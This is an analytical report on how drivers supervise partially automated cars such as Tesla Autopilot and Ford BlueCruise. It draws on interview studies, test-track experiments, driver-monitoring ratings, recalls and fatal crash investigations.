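Of the drivers interviewed, 82% had both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, and 18% had only Autopilot. Both are Level 2 systems. Autopilot was meant for motorways. FSD Beta, which Tesla was then testing with selected owners in the United States and Canada, could also change lanes, turn at junctions and follow a route through a city. On average, the drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months and FSD Beta for eight.

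The researchers recruited participants through Tesla groups on sites such as Reddit, Discord and Facebook, and asked them to suggest others. Tesla had already selected who received FSD Beta, choosing drivers with high safety scores and people such as presidents of owners' clubs. The resulting sample had an average age of 43 and was 91% men and 30% engineers.

The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 78 minutes on average. Participants worked through a list of questions on their own screens while the interviewer listened and sometimes asked for more detail. The questions covered when participants felt unsafe, how much they trusted each system, and where they put their hands, eyes and feet. None of the questions mentioned meaningful human control, a concept Suryana and his co-authors applied afterwards.

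They analysed 99 of the 103 interviews, and say in the later paper that they dropped four conducted in German. But Nordhoff and colleagues list five German interviews, and the later paper quotes one of them. The discrepancy is too small to matter much.

The researchers used a keyword search to find relevant passages. A program reduced each transcript to its main words, looked for a term such as "brake", and then checked the next 20 words for a related term such as "safe" or "trust". One driver complained that the car braked hard for no reason during a left turn, which felt unsafe. The program found "brake", then found "safe" inside "unsafe", and extracted the passage for a researcher to read and classify. The method is quick, but it would miss a driver who described a similar event in different words, such as by saying that the car had stopped dead and scared her.

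### When the car does not do what the driver wants

In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) classified each passage by whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want, such as slowing early enough for a stop sign, and by whether the driver had felt safe.

| Manoeuvre | Felt safe, car matched driver's reasons | Felt safe, mismatch | Felt unsafe, car matched driver's reasons | Felt unsafe, mismatch |
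|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Braking | 19 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Lane changing | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Lane keeping | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These are counts of passages, so they don't show how often Teslas brake badly.

All 21 cases of braking that felt unsafe were mismatches, but this is less informative than it looks because the researchers judged both safety and mismatch from the same passage. A driver who complains of dangerous braking has more or less said that it wasn't what she wanted. The seven mismatches that felt safe are more interesting, and they make up a quarter of the 28 braking mismatches in which the driver mentioned feeling safe or unsafe.

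Some of these drivers felt safe because they could easily take over. One braked manually whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, and reported never feeling unsafe. Another kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Tracking applies to the driver and car together, so these cases are hardly failures of tracking, but the 2024 analysis scored only the car. Such drivers have good reason to feel safe as long as they keep watching the road.

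Other drivers felt safe because they thought the car knew better. One had noticed Autopilot moving into a lane that didn't look faster, only for that lane to speed up about ten seconds later. This happened so often that the driver ruled out coincidence. The inference is reasonable for lane choice, but a driver who has learned that the car's odd decisions usually turn out well will be slower to intervene when it follows the old white lines towards a barrier.

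The results for trust are similar. Drivers expressed trust in the braking in eight passages where it matched their reasons and in two where it did not. They expressed distrust in six passages, and in five of these the braking did not match their reasons. In the sixth, a driver said that Autopilot could probably brake faster than a person, but that he always had to rely on himself. Suryana and colleagues classify this as a lack of trust, though it is roughly the attitude a driver needs to supervise a Level 2 car.

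### Does the car work as Tesla describes?

The second analysis, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), included the manufacturer's expectations as well as the driver's. It applied two criteria to each passage: whether a feature behaved as Tesla's website describes it, and whether the driver felt safe with the feature and trusted it. The first criterion was adapted from an international standard called Safety of the Intended Functionality. The analysis covered four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance, which steers the car back towards its lane.

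Blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance did best, meeting both criteria in more than 80% of the passages about them. One driver, who has no peripheral vision on the right, said the display made it harder to merge into another car by accident. Another constantly checked the car's picture of its surroundings against the view outside for objects the car had missed. For that driver, the display was close to a usable explanation, because it could reveal an error before the car acted on it. The same kind of display mainly gave a third driver confidence, which is useful only if it is justified.

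Many of the drivers quoted on lane departure avoidance were actually describing Autopilot's ordinary steering on long trips. One had driven 7,500 miles from Connecticut to California and back, using Autopilot for almost all of the motorway driving, and called the system pretty much flawless. Another trusted the car to stay in its lane and so paid less attention to lane position. When Autopilot steers well, drivers get less practice at checking lane position, which is what goes wrong at the roadworks.

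Emergency braking and collision warnings sometimes detected a vehicle that the driver had not seen, but they also produced "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. One driver had to steer around a piece of wood on the motorway because the car had neither braked nor given a warning. Another driver's display restarted about every three seconds and set off the collision alarm each time.

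Some features worked as Tesla describes but still bothered drivers. One car gave a warning and braked sharply for a vehicle turning about 200 metres ahead, and its driver worried about being hit from behind. Another stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked cars. Suryana and colleagues treat these as cases in which the car met the manufacturer's expectations but not the driver's. Several of these findings come from one driver each.

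The 2024 analysis found passages in which a feature failed and the driver still felt safe, but the 2025 analysis found none. Since both used the same interviews, the difference must come from the method. The 2024 analysis counted a failure whenever the car did something other than what the driver wanted. By that definition, a car that slows a little late for a stop sign has failed even if it is working as Tesla intended, and the driver can calmly press the brake. The 2025 analysis counted a failure only when a feature didn't work as Tesla describes. When emergency braking fails in this way, the car has either missed an obstacle or braked for nothing, and few drivers would feel safe in either case.

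Drivers also can't describe a failure that they didn't notice. If the blind-spot monitor misses a motorcyclist and the driver doesn't see him either, she feels safe and has nothing to tell an interviewer. Interviews are therefore a poor way to find silent failures, and the absence of such cases in 2025 is weak evidence that drivers notice when a feature fails.

Tesla's description is also an awkward standard for judging whether the system has failed. One car stayed in a lane that became a turning lane and drove straight through it. Suryana and colleagues classify this as a failure, although they say the feature was working as intended because it kept the car in a lane. They also note that Tesla's manual already mentions trouble with obscured lane markings and rain. If a warning in the manual makes a failure part of the intended behaviour, a manufacturer could meet the standard by adding more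 warnings. The NTSB found that Autopilot in the Williston crash was not designed to identify a crossing lorry, so a driver can presumably be killed even when the car behaves as designed.

### Hands, attention and responsibility

Suryana and colleagues assessed tracing only for the driver, because Tesla makes the driver responsible. They took their criteria from an email Tesla sent to FSD Beta users before giving them access. In it, Tesla warned that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told users to keep their hands on the wheel, pay constant attention and be ready to act immediately. The table shows how many drivers mentioned each theme.

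| Criterion | Theme | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
| | One hand | 13 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 16 |
| Knowledge: staying alert | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | Attention on motorways | 7 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 26 |
| Capability: corrective action | Control of the steering wheel | 19 |
| | Control of the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 28 |
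| Moral awareness | Agrees to maintain control and responsibility | 19 |

A driver could mention several themes, so the rows overlap.

Drivers most commonly said that both their alertness and their readiness to act depended on which system they were using. They relaxed with Autopilot on the motorway and were tense with FSD Beta in town. One interviewee reported paying 80% of normal attention with Autopilot and 200% with FSD Beta. Another, according to Nordhoff and colleagues, had taken over from FSD Beta 43 times during an 11-mile round trip. Tesla's email asked for extra caution with FSD Beta, but it also told Autopilot users to remain alert, so the instructions can explain only part of the difference. Drivers mostly attributed it to errors. With FSD Beta, errors reminded them every few hundred metres why they had to supervise the car, whereas they could use Autopilot for hours without such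 a reminder.

Some Tesla drivers had largely stopped supervising Autopilot. Nordhoff and colleagues count 46 drivers who described complacency or looking away from the road, 21 who drove hands-free and 15 who let their minds wander or grew drowsy. One claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. But 47 said Autopilot made them more aware of the traffic, because they no longer had to think about small steering corrections. Both effects could occur in the same driver, since attention freed from steering can go to other cars or to a phone.

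The figure of 39 drivers with both hands on the wheel is probably too high. Interviewers asked whether drivers typically kept their "hands" on the wheel at all times, and Suryana and colleagues quote a plain "I do" as an example of driving with both hands. In the same interviews, Nordhoff and colleagues found 63 drivers who described driving one-handed with Autopilot. Hand position may also be a poor indicator of attention. One driver admitted to nodding off with both hands on the wheel, so the car did not detect it.

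The only group the table lists under moral awareness is the 19 drivers who accepted responsibility. Up to four others could have rejected it without appearing, because Suryana and colleagues kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned. The question is missing from the published questionnaire, so the researchers inferred it from drivers who read it aloud. One of the 19 said he would lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. This shows that he understood his legal position, but tracing requires him to recognise a moral responsibility.

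Accepting responsibility did not reliably keep drivers attentive. Several drivers had hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate the pressure of a hand, and one decided to remove the weight only after briefly falling asleep 17 or 18 hours into a drive. Suryana and colleagues conclude that moral responsibility alone is not enough, and that neither system fully meets the requirements of meaningful human control. They recommend stricter reminders about hand position on motorways than in cities, because drivers relax where the system seems most reliable. Such reminders might keep more hands on the wheel, but they would not have woken the driver who fell asleep.

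### Knowing the rules and knowing the limits

In the 2025 analysis, drivers have "knowledge" if they know that they must stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel. Santoni de Sio and colleagues ask for more, including theoretical knowledge of how the system functions. A driver could follow both of Tesla's rules without knowing that the car may not react to a plank on the road, may stop detecting a neighbouring car in bright sunlight or may fail to recognise a lorry crossing ahead. She would meet the 2025 criterion but couldn't predict where she would probably have to intervene.

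The questions are also a poor measure of whether drivers know the rules, because they are about what drivers typically do. One driver who sometimes looked away for a couple of minutes added, "I know you shouldn't do that." Another might keep both hands on the wheel out of habit, without having read the instructions. Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers knew they had to stay alert and therefore formally satisfied this part of tracing, even though their behaviour varied. Their conclusion is very weak evidence about whether drivers understand the car.

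In 48 of Nordhoff's interviews, drivers described using Autopilot in conditions for which Tesla had not designed it, such as city streets, roundabouts and unmarked roads. One driver hadn't realised at first that it was meant for motorways. Another knew this but used it in town all the time, even though it didn't work very well there. An explanation might have helped the first driver, but the second would have learned nothing new from it. Nordhoff and colleagues count both kinds of driver together, along with people who were curious or trusted the car too much, so the total doesn't show how many lacked knowledge.

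Suryana and colleagues defend their approach by citing another analysis, by Nordhoff and Marjan Hagenzieker, which they say shows that participants generally understood the system's limitations. That is plausible, because people who join Tesla forums and pass Tesla's screening probably know more about their cars than the average buyer. They may also like their cars more and excuse faults more easily.

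Nobody checked the drivers' accounts against data from their cars. People also tend to present themselves to researchers as careful, so the counts of misuse are probably too low. Judging the passages required interpretation, and Suryana and colleagues suggest that future studies have coders check one another's work.

The software has also changed since 2022, and was already changing then. One driver recalled that automatic lane changes used to cut off other cars but had become about as safe as the driver's own. A buyer today could not rely on what these drivers had learned about their cars' weaknesses, and after enough updates, neither could the drivers themselves.

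### Who teaches the driver

The product's name is the first explanation a buyer gets. In its email, Tesla called the system "Full Self-Driving" and, in the next sentence, told drivers always to keep their hands on the wheel. The interviewers asked whether Autopilot makes driving autonomous and whether it is a hands-on feature. The answers would have tested drivers' beliefs more directly, but Suryana and colleagues did not include them in their measure of knowledge. They would still have revealed little about the effect of the name, because the drivers had two years' experience and a name is most likely to mislead somebody in a showroom or on a first drive.

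Tesla's manual is more precise, but drivers still have to work out what its descriptions mean on the road. Suryana and colleagues report that drivers had safety concerns when they encountered limitations listed in the manual. Some may not have read it, and others may have read that rain can interfere with the cameras but been unable to picture what the car would do, or how quickly.

In a survey reported in *Driver training challenges, barriers and needs arising from ADAS development* (Rodak and Pełka, 2023), more than half of drivers admitted that they had learned how their assistance systems work from their own mistakes. One of the Tesla drivers had trusted Autopilot too much at first, hit some debris, and realised that he was "not a passenger". The collision did little harm because the debris was small, but drivers should not have to learn how Autopilot handles crossing lorries in the same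 way.

*A practitioner’s View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) reports a meeting of about two hours among eleven Dutch driving examiners in September 2018. The examiners complained that nobody takes responsibility for drivers' understanding, and said that buyers often receive no instruction about the systems in their cars. They didn't blame the buyers or anyone else involved, and pointed out that training new drivers was not their own job. One of their examples was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front. If a driver forgets to switch it off in heavy traffic, the car may accelerate on the exit ramp because the slow vehicle ahead has gone.

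The examiners thought monitoring should not be a key driving task, partly because of their own experience. They monitor candidates for a living, and they found this so demanding, and so dependent on long training, that they did not think everyone could learn it. They even recommended abolishing Levels 3 and 4, which they thought would increase the driver's monitoring role. But drivers have to monitor constantly at Level 2, not Level 3, so the examiners' argument is strongest against the Level 2 cars already on sale.

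Heikoop and colleagues worked from minutes and the lead author's recollection, and they stress that the conclusions are theirs, not the examiners'. The group also disagreed about training. Some thought drivers could learn to anticipate a system step by step in lessons, while others thought its decisions would be too opaque and only repeated use would help. Research cited in the paper offers some support for each view. In one study, drivers with experience of adaptive cruise control responded faster to a potentially dangerous situation, but not when the car also steered, as a Level 2 car does. In another study, of fully automated driving, suitable training reduced excessive trust.

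Licensing bodies have been slow to address training in driver assistance systems. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, describes a 2020 analysis which concluded that special training could be worthwhile but need not be part of ordinary lessons or the licence. It also reports that driving examiners unanimously want attention paid to the most common assistance systems. Since then, Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) have consulted driving instructors for *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues asked eight senior assessors to think aloud while using a simulated Level 3 system in real traffic jams. The study aimed to help licensing organisations decide how to test drivers.

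A Dutch project, *Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam*, has produced an assessment matrix that examiners can use to judge whether a candidate uses assistance systems safely. The examiners interviewed for it wanted the exam to focus on safety-critical skills and wanted more training themselves. Such an exam could catch a learner who forgets to switch off cruise control before the exit, but it could hardly test how she would react to a lorry the car failed to recognise, since no examiner can stage that on a public road.

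## Attentive drivers who still hit the obstacle

In a test-track study by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 106 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour and then headed for an object in its lane. For 30 of the drivers, the car braked by itself at the last moment. The other 76 had to avoid the object themselves, and 21 (28%) hit it. Almost all of those 21 were looking at the road ahead in the final two seconds, and some had their hands on the wheel.

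### Half an hour behind another car

The participants all worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 and followed another car at up to 70 km/h on an otherwise empty track near Gothenburg. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about 60 metres, or three seconds, to steer or brake. The driver could have seen the object earlier from a bend, more than ten seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it again.

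The researchers varied what drivers learned beforehand and what reminders they received.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief request to supervise a "self-driving car" | None | None (car braked by itself) |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's role and the car's limits | Eyes on road | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30-minute class on limits and risky situations | Eyes on road | 7 |
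| 3 | 30 | Same class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | 9 |

In Experiment 1, only one driver steered before the car braked. Eleven of the 30 drivers had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for nearly 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the object appeared.

The reminders largely kept drivers' eyes on the road. A researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a dashboard message when, for example, the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. Nobody in Experiment 2 looked away for more than eight seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers in Experiments 2 and 3 had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in Experiment 1.

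The class in Experiment 3 explicitly taught drivers that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Most took it between a day and two weeks before the drive, yet 16 of the 60 hit the object. Requiring hands on the wheel did not help either. Of the nine drivers who crashed under that rule, seven had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds earlier.

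Instructions and reminders may still help drivers avoid the obstacle. Because the car braked by itself in Experiment 1, no group faced the obstacle without them, and such a group might have crashed far more often. Victor and colleagues could also have missed a moderate benefit from holding the wheel, because each side of the comparison had only 30 drivers. But their results show that a substantial minority of drivers can crash despite both instructions and reminders.

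Experiencing an earlier failure by the car did not reliably protect drivers either. Halfway through Experiment 2, the car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did not intervene, and the car eventually steered back by itself. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Some drivers may even have wrongly concluded from the drift that the car corrects its own mistakes.

### What the drivers expected

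Most of the drivers who crashed in Experiment 3 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver in Experiment 2 had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites a further analysis of the interviews in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

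Pipkorn and colleagues went back to the videos of the 76 drives and timed when each driver looked surprised, took hold of the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who reported high trust in the car typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, while those who reported low trust began 1.9 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds. Roughly half of the drivers who crashed never steered at all.

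The drivers may have been waiting for the car to brake. As an obstacle gets closer, it grows in the driver's field of view, and someone driving manually reacts once it is growing too fast. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of this growth, because she would see the same thing just before a normal automatic stop. By the time it is obvious that the car won't brake, she has very little distance left in which to react. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the drivers' delayed reactions.

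Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, and a driver who had just swerved around a rubbish bag might well decide that she had never trusted the car. Distrust also may not protect everyone. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, mention a study of health software in which the automation induced errors in people who stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust it.

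In Experiment 3, the drivers who crashed were at least twice as likely as the others to glance away during each five-second stretch of the approach. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the half-hour drive. Poor attention and misplaced trust therefore often went together. But every driver who crashed in Experiment 2 looked ahead for the final five seconds, so they did not need a reminder to look.

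A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar delay. Drivers first braked or steered later, and closer to a collision, with the automation on than when driving manually. There was little sign that they were slower to look at the hazard. The study reports an isolated difference in when drivers first looked at a pedestrian as a possible false positive.

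To intervene in time, the driver of a partly automated car has to know both that there is an obstacle and that the car will not avoid it. In manual driving, she needs to know only about the obstacle, because nobody else will act. She can see the obstacle by watching the road, but she can't tell that the car won't respond until it has already failed to. Drivers had been told in the class that the car would not avoid such an obstacle, but for some of them, half an hour of flawless driving seems to have outweighed that warning.

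### Three failures of supervision

A driver reading a message on her phone may not see the obstacle at all. The remedy is to get her eyes back on the road, as reminders did on the test track.

A driver who is already looking may fail to recognise that the car isn't handling the situation, and another reminder to look won't help her. She needs to know, in time to act, which obstacles the car has detected and what it is about to do. Alternatively, designers can stop her from expecting the car to act on its own. Victor and colleagues recommend either automation that does not rely on the driver or a car that makes it unmistakable that she is in charge and must share control throughout. Less precise lane keeping would be hard to sell, but Pipkorn and colleagues suggest it might lower drivers' trust and make them steer more often.

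Finally, a driver may recognise the failure but lack the time or means to respond. She needs an earlier warning, a lower speed, emergency braking that works, or a rule that keeps the system off roads where its errors leave too little room to recover. These are mostly decisions for manufacturers and regulators.

Wrongly expecting the car to brake can also make a driver react too late. Drivers on the test track had enough time to react, since 55 of the 76 avoided the object, but some of the others spent that time waiting for the car to brake. A crash report might then describe a driver who reacted too late, although her mistake was about what the car would do.

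### How a car checks that the driver is watching

Driver monitoring, the industry's main remedy, targets drivers who don't watch the road. The older method, used in the Williston Tesla, measures the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. A relaxed hand may apply too little force to register, so drivers learn to nudge the wheel occasionally. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study of why drivers and automation switch the system off, one Tesla user described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and then made them take over. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

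Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of her gaze and sorts it into zones, such as the road or the central screen. A timer starts when her gaze leaves the road, and if she doesn't look back before it runs out, the car alerts her. If she ignores the alert, the car adds sounds or stronger messages and may eventually slow down.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has set times for these steps. According to Fortune (2024), it wants the car to give visible and audible alerts within 10 seconds if the driver's eyes are off the road or her hands aren't ready to steer. Before 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind of alert or begin an emergency slowdown. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers more than 300 metres in 10 seconds. The obstacle on the test track was in full view for about three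 seconds, so a car could meet this standard and still hit something before giving its first alert.

### What the ratings found

IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. It tested 14 systems from nine manufacturers and rated one acceptable (Teammate in the Lexus LS), two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). For a good rating, IIHS requires a system to monitor both gaze and hand position, among other things. None of the 14 met every requirement for driver monitoring, though Fortune reports that Ford's came close.

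The ratings apply to the models IIHS tested at the time, and its president said manufacturers were already preparing changes, many by software update. The ratings measure whether a car has the safeguards, not how many crashes they prevent. IIHS sees no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and calls it a convenience feature.

Ford's near miss looks less impressive given two fatal crashes shortly before it. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines how two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles while using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. One hit a car stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing that car's driver. The other hit two stopped cars in a roadworks zone in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked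 or steered before impact.

The San Antonio driver repeatedly looked away, probably at the navigation screen. Ford's camera system reset its timer when a driver glanced briefly at the road. Suppose, for example, that an alert comes after five seconds of looking away. A driver who repeatedly looks at the screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second will never trigger it, although she is watching the road only a ninth of the time. The NTSB asked Ford to add up short distractions over a longer period. The reminders in Victor's experiments already did this, responding when drivers had looked away for most of a 12 or 17 second period.

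In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Ford's system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it, so she could have used her phone without getting an alert. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had adequate opportunity to see and avoid the hazard. According to CBT News, the NTSB also concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise. That is worrying evidence about newer monitoring, though it concerns one manufacturer's system.

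### What followed the Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to try to improve how drivers supervise Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had spent two years investigating the system. In its defect report, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised a software update. NHTSA then closed its investigation, having found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

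NHTSA immediately opened a new investigation into whether the update worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. In tests with the camera covered, NHTSA found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. If the same holds on the road, a driver could undo at least that part of the improvement by covering the camera with tape. NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to the remedy and could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

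Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed. One would also need to know how far the cars had driven with Autopilot on and how often similar cars crashed without the update. The failed comparison in the camera test is stronger evidence because it concerns what the update was supposed to change.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This would be an excellent result for an ordinary recall, such as one for a faulty brake part. Here it shows only that almost every car received the new software, not whether drivers supervise any better.

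### The case for monitoring, and what it leaves out

Monitoring the driver can help even when the automation fails silently. A car often cannot detect its own mistake, but it may well be able to detect that the driver is looking at her lap, and a driver who is looking up has a chance to catch the error. Monitoring also works throughout the drive, whereas a driver may have forgotten what she was taught. Both Ford drivers had failed to watch the road, and better monitoring is an obvious response.

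In Pipkorn and colleagues' study, 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object, and they tended to look surprised earlier than the 21 who crashed. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that noticing an obstacle early can compensate for expecting too much of the car. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which slow responses to attention reminders were a sign of higher crash risk. A car could use such responses to identify drivers who need more than another reminder, and perhaps switch the automation off sooner for them.

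A camera can't record what the driver believes. A driver who knows that the car will not stop for a rubbish bag may look at the bag in exactly the same way as one who is sure that it will, and the monitoring system would treat both as attentive. In 2020, the European Patent Office published an application entitled *System and method for detecting and/or preventing automation expectation mismatch in vehicle*, for a method of estimating the risk that a driver expects more of the automation than it can do, though a patent application is not evidence that the method works.

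The usual reminders don't correct a driver's belief that the car will handle the obstacle. "Keep eyes on road" only tells her where to look, and she may reasonably think it means she should watch the car deal with the traffic. The car can't warn her about an object it hasn't detected, so she needs either to see a continuous display of what it has detected or to do enough of the driving herself that she never waits for it to act.

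Better monitoring also can't make up for a lack of time. On the test track, the researcher watching each driver's face was arguably a better monitor than many production cameras, and 28% of drivers still crashed. The NTSB's recommendations on the Ford crashes partly reflect this. Besides better monitoring, the agency called for working emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on and for tighter limits on speed.

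### Would drivers with more experience do better?

The test-track result may exaggerate the danger on real roads. Two test leaders sat in the car, the obstacles were soft, and some drivers said that hitting the object would probably have been harmless. Two of the five who crashed in Experiment 2 had actively decided not to intervene. Indifference to a rubbish bag probably doesn't explain the crashes, though, because drivers hit the inflatable car about as often (8 of 30, compared with 13 of 46 for the bag). Victor and colleagues also had no manual-driving group, so nobody knows how many drivers would have hit the object without automation.

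Situations like the one on the test track also occur on public roads. In both Ford crashes, a car ahead swerved around the stationary vehicle moments before the Ford hit it. But the Ford drivers were distracted, so their crashes do not confirm that attentive drivers make the same mistake on public roads. The evidence that attentive drivers make this mistake still comes mainly from the track and the simulator.

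Participants had half an hour's experience with their car, whereas an owner may have years. Whether the extra experience helps probably depends on how often she has seen the car fail. Full Self-Driving Beta's frequent errors kept the interviewed Tesla drivers alert, and drivers also learn from such errors where to expect the next one. Those errors help less with a kind of obstacle the driver has never encountered, and having safely passed thousands of lorries may make a driver more confident about one parked across the road. The NTSB ruled out the driver's experience with his car as a factor in the San Antonio crash.

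Newer software should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may not be easier to catch. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this problem for safety drivers, who supervise automated cars during road tests. Safety drivers report the errors they notice most easily and engineers correct them, so over time the remaining errors tend to be those that people are worst at detecting and dealing with. If owners' reports shape software updates in the same way, the updates will remove the faults an experienced driver knows, and her experience will be of little use against the rest.

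## Who was held responsible after drivers overrode the system

A driver who presses the accelerator in a partly automated car takes control of the speed, but the software may keep steering. Drivers did this before two fatal Tesla crashes, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 and in Katy, Texas, in June 2026. A jury divided the fault for the Key Largo crash between the driver and Tesla. Prosecutors charged the driver in the Katy crash with manslaughter, and the victim's family sued both him and Tesla.

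### Key Largo, April 2019

George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with hardly any lighting. Autopilot's cruise control kept to 45 mph on roads like this, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). Then he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which was pushed into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

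Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom listed the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 46 metres away, and showed only a visual alert. McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), about 11 seconds away at his speed.

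McGee had stopped paying attention before. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", about one every four days, in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he had ignored its reminders. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second. Tesla recorded all this but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

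McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that stopping for them was his job. But he also testified that "if there was a parked car, it would stop and not hit it". A driver can sincerely accept that he is responsible for stopping and still believe the car will stop for a parked car if he fails to, which gives him less to fear from looking away.

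### Katy, June 2026

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a brick house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, gives the preliminary findings. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the current name of Tesla's Level 2 system for city streets and motorways. Data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed in daylight on a dry road, at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

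Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* summarises the criminal complaint. Prosecutors allege that the driver first used the accelerator to take the car through a stop sign. At a later junction, the software signalled left and began to turn towards his next food delivery, but he pressed the accelerator again, the steering wheel straightened, and the car entered a cul-de-sac. He then allegedly held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds and never braked. Investigators found no stuck pedal or other mechanical fault. On his phone they found searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid".

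The driver's account is different, and it changed. He told investigators that the last thing he remembered was using Full Self-Driving on a highway. He told paramedics that he remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and also said that he had "passed out". Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. These results make it less likely that he passed out but don't rule it out, since people sometimes faint without a cause that a hospital can find. No court had tested either version when the complaint became public.

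The NTSB has not cleared the software, although The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* treats its report as doing so. The agency has established that the driver's accelerator pedal was fully down, but it is still investigating the probable cause, and NHTSA has opened its own special investigation. The Avila family's lawsuit alleges that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated unintentionally, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026). The pedal data are strong evidence against unintended acceleration, but they don't show whether the software could have recognised that the street was ending, or what it should have done about it.

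### What the pedal leaves on

Drivers know pedal override from ordinary cruise control, where pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster and releasing it returns the car to the set speed. In a Level 2 car, the software can keep steering while the driver presses the accelerator. The complaint in the Katy case describes the same division, with the driver controlling the speed and the software controlling the steering, the turns and the destination.

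| | Key Largo | Katy |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Never more than 20% | 100% |
| Who set the speed | Driver | Driver |
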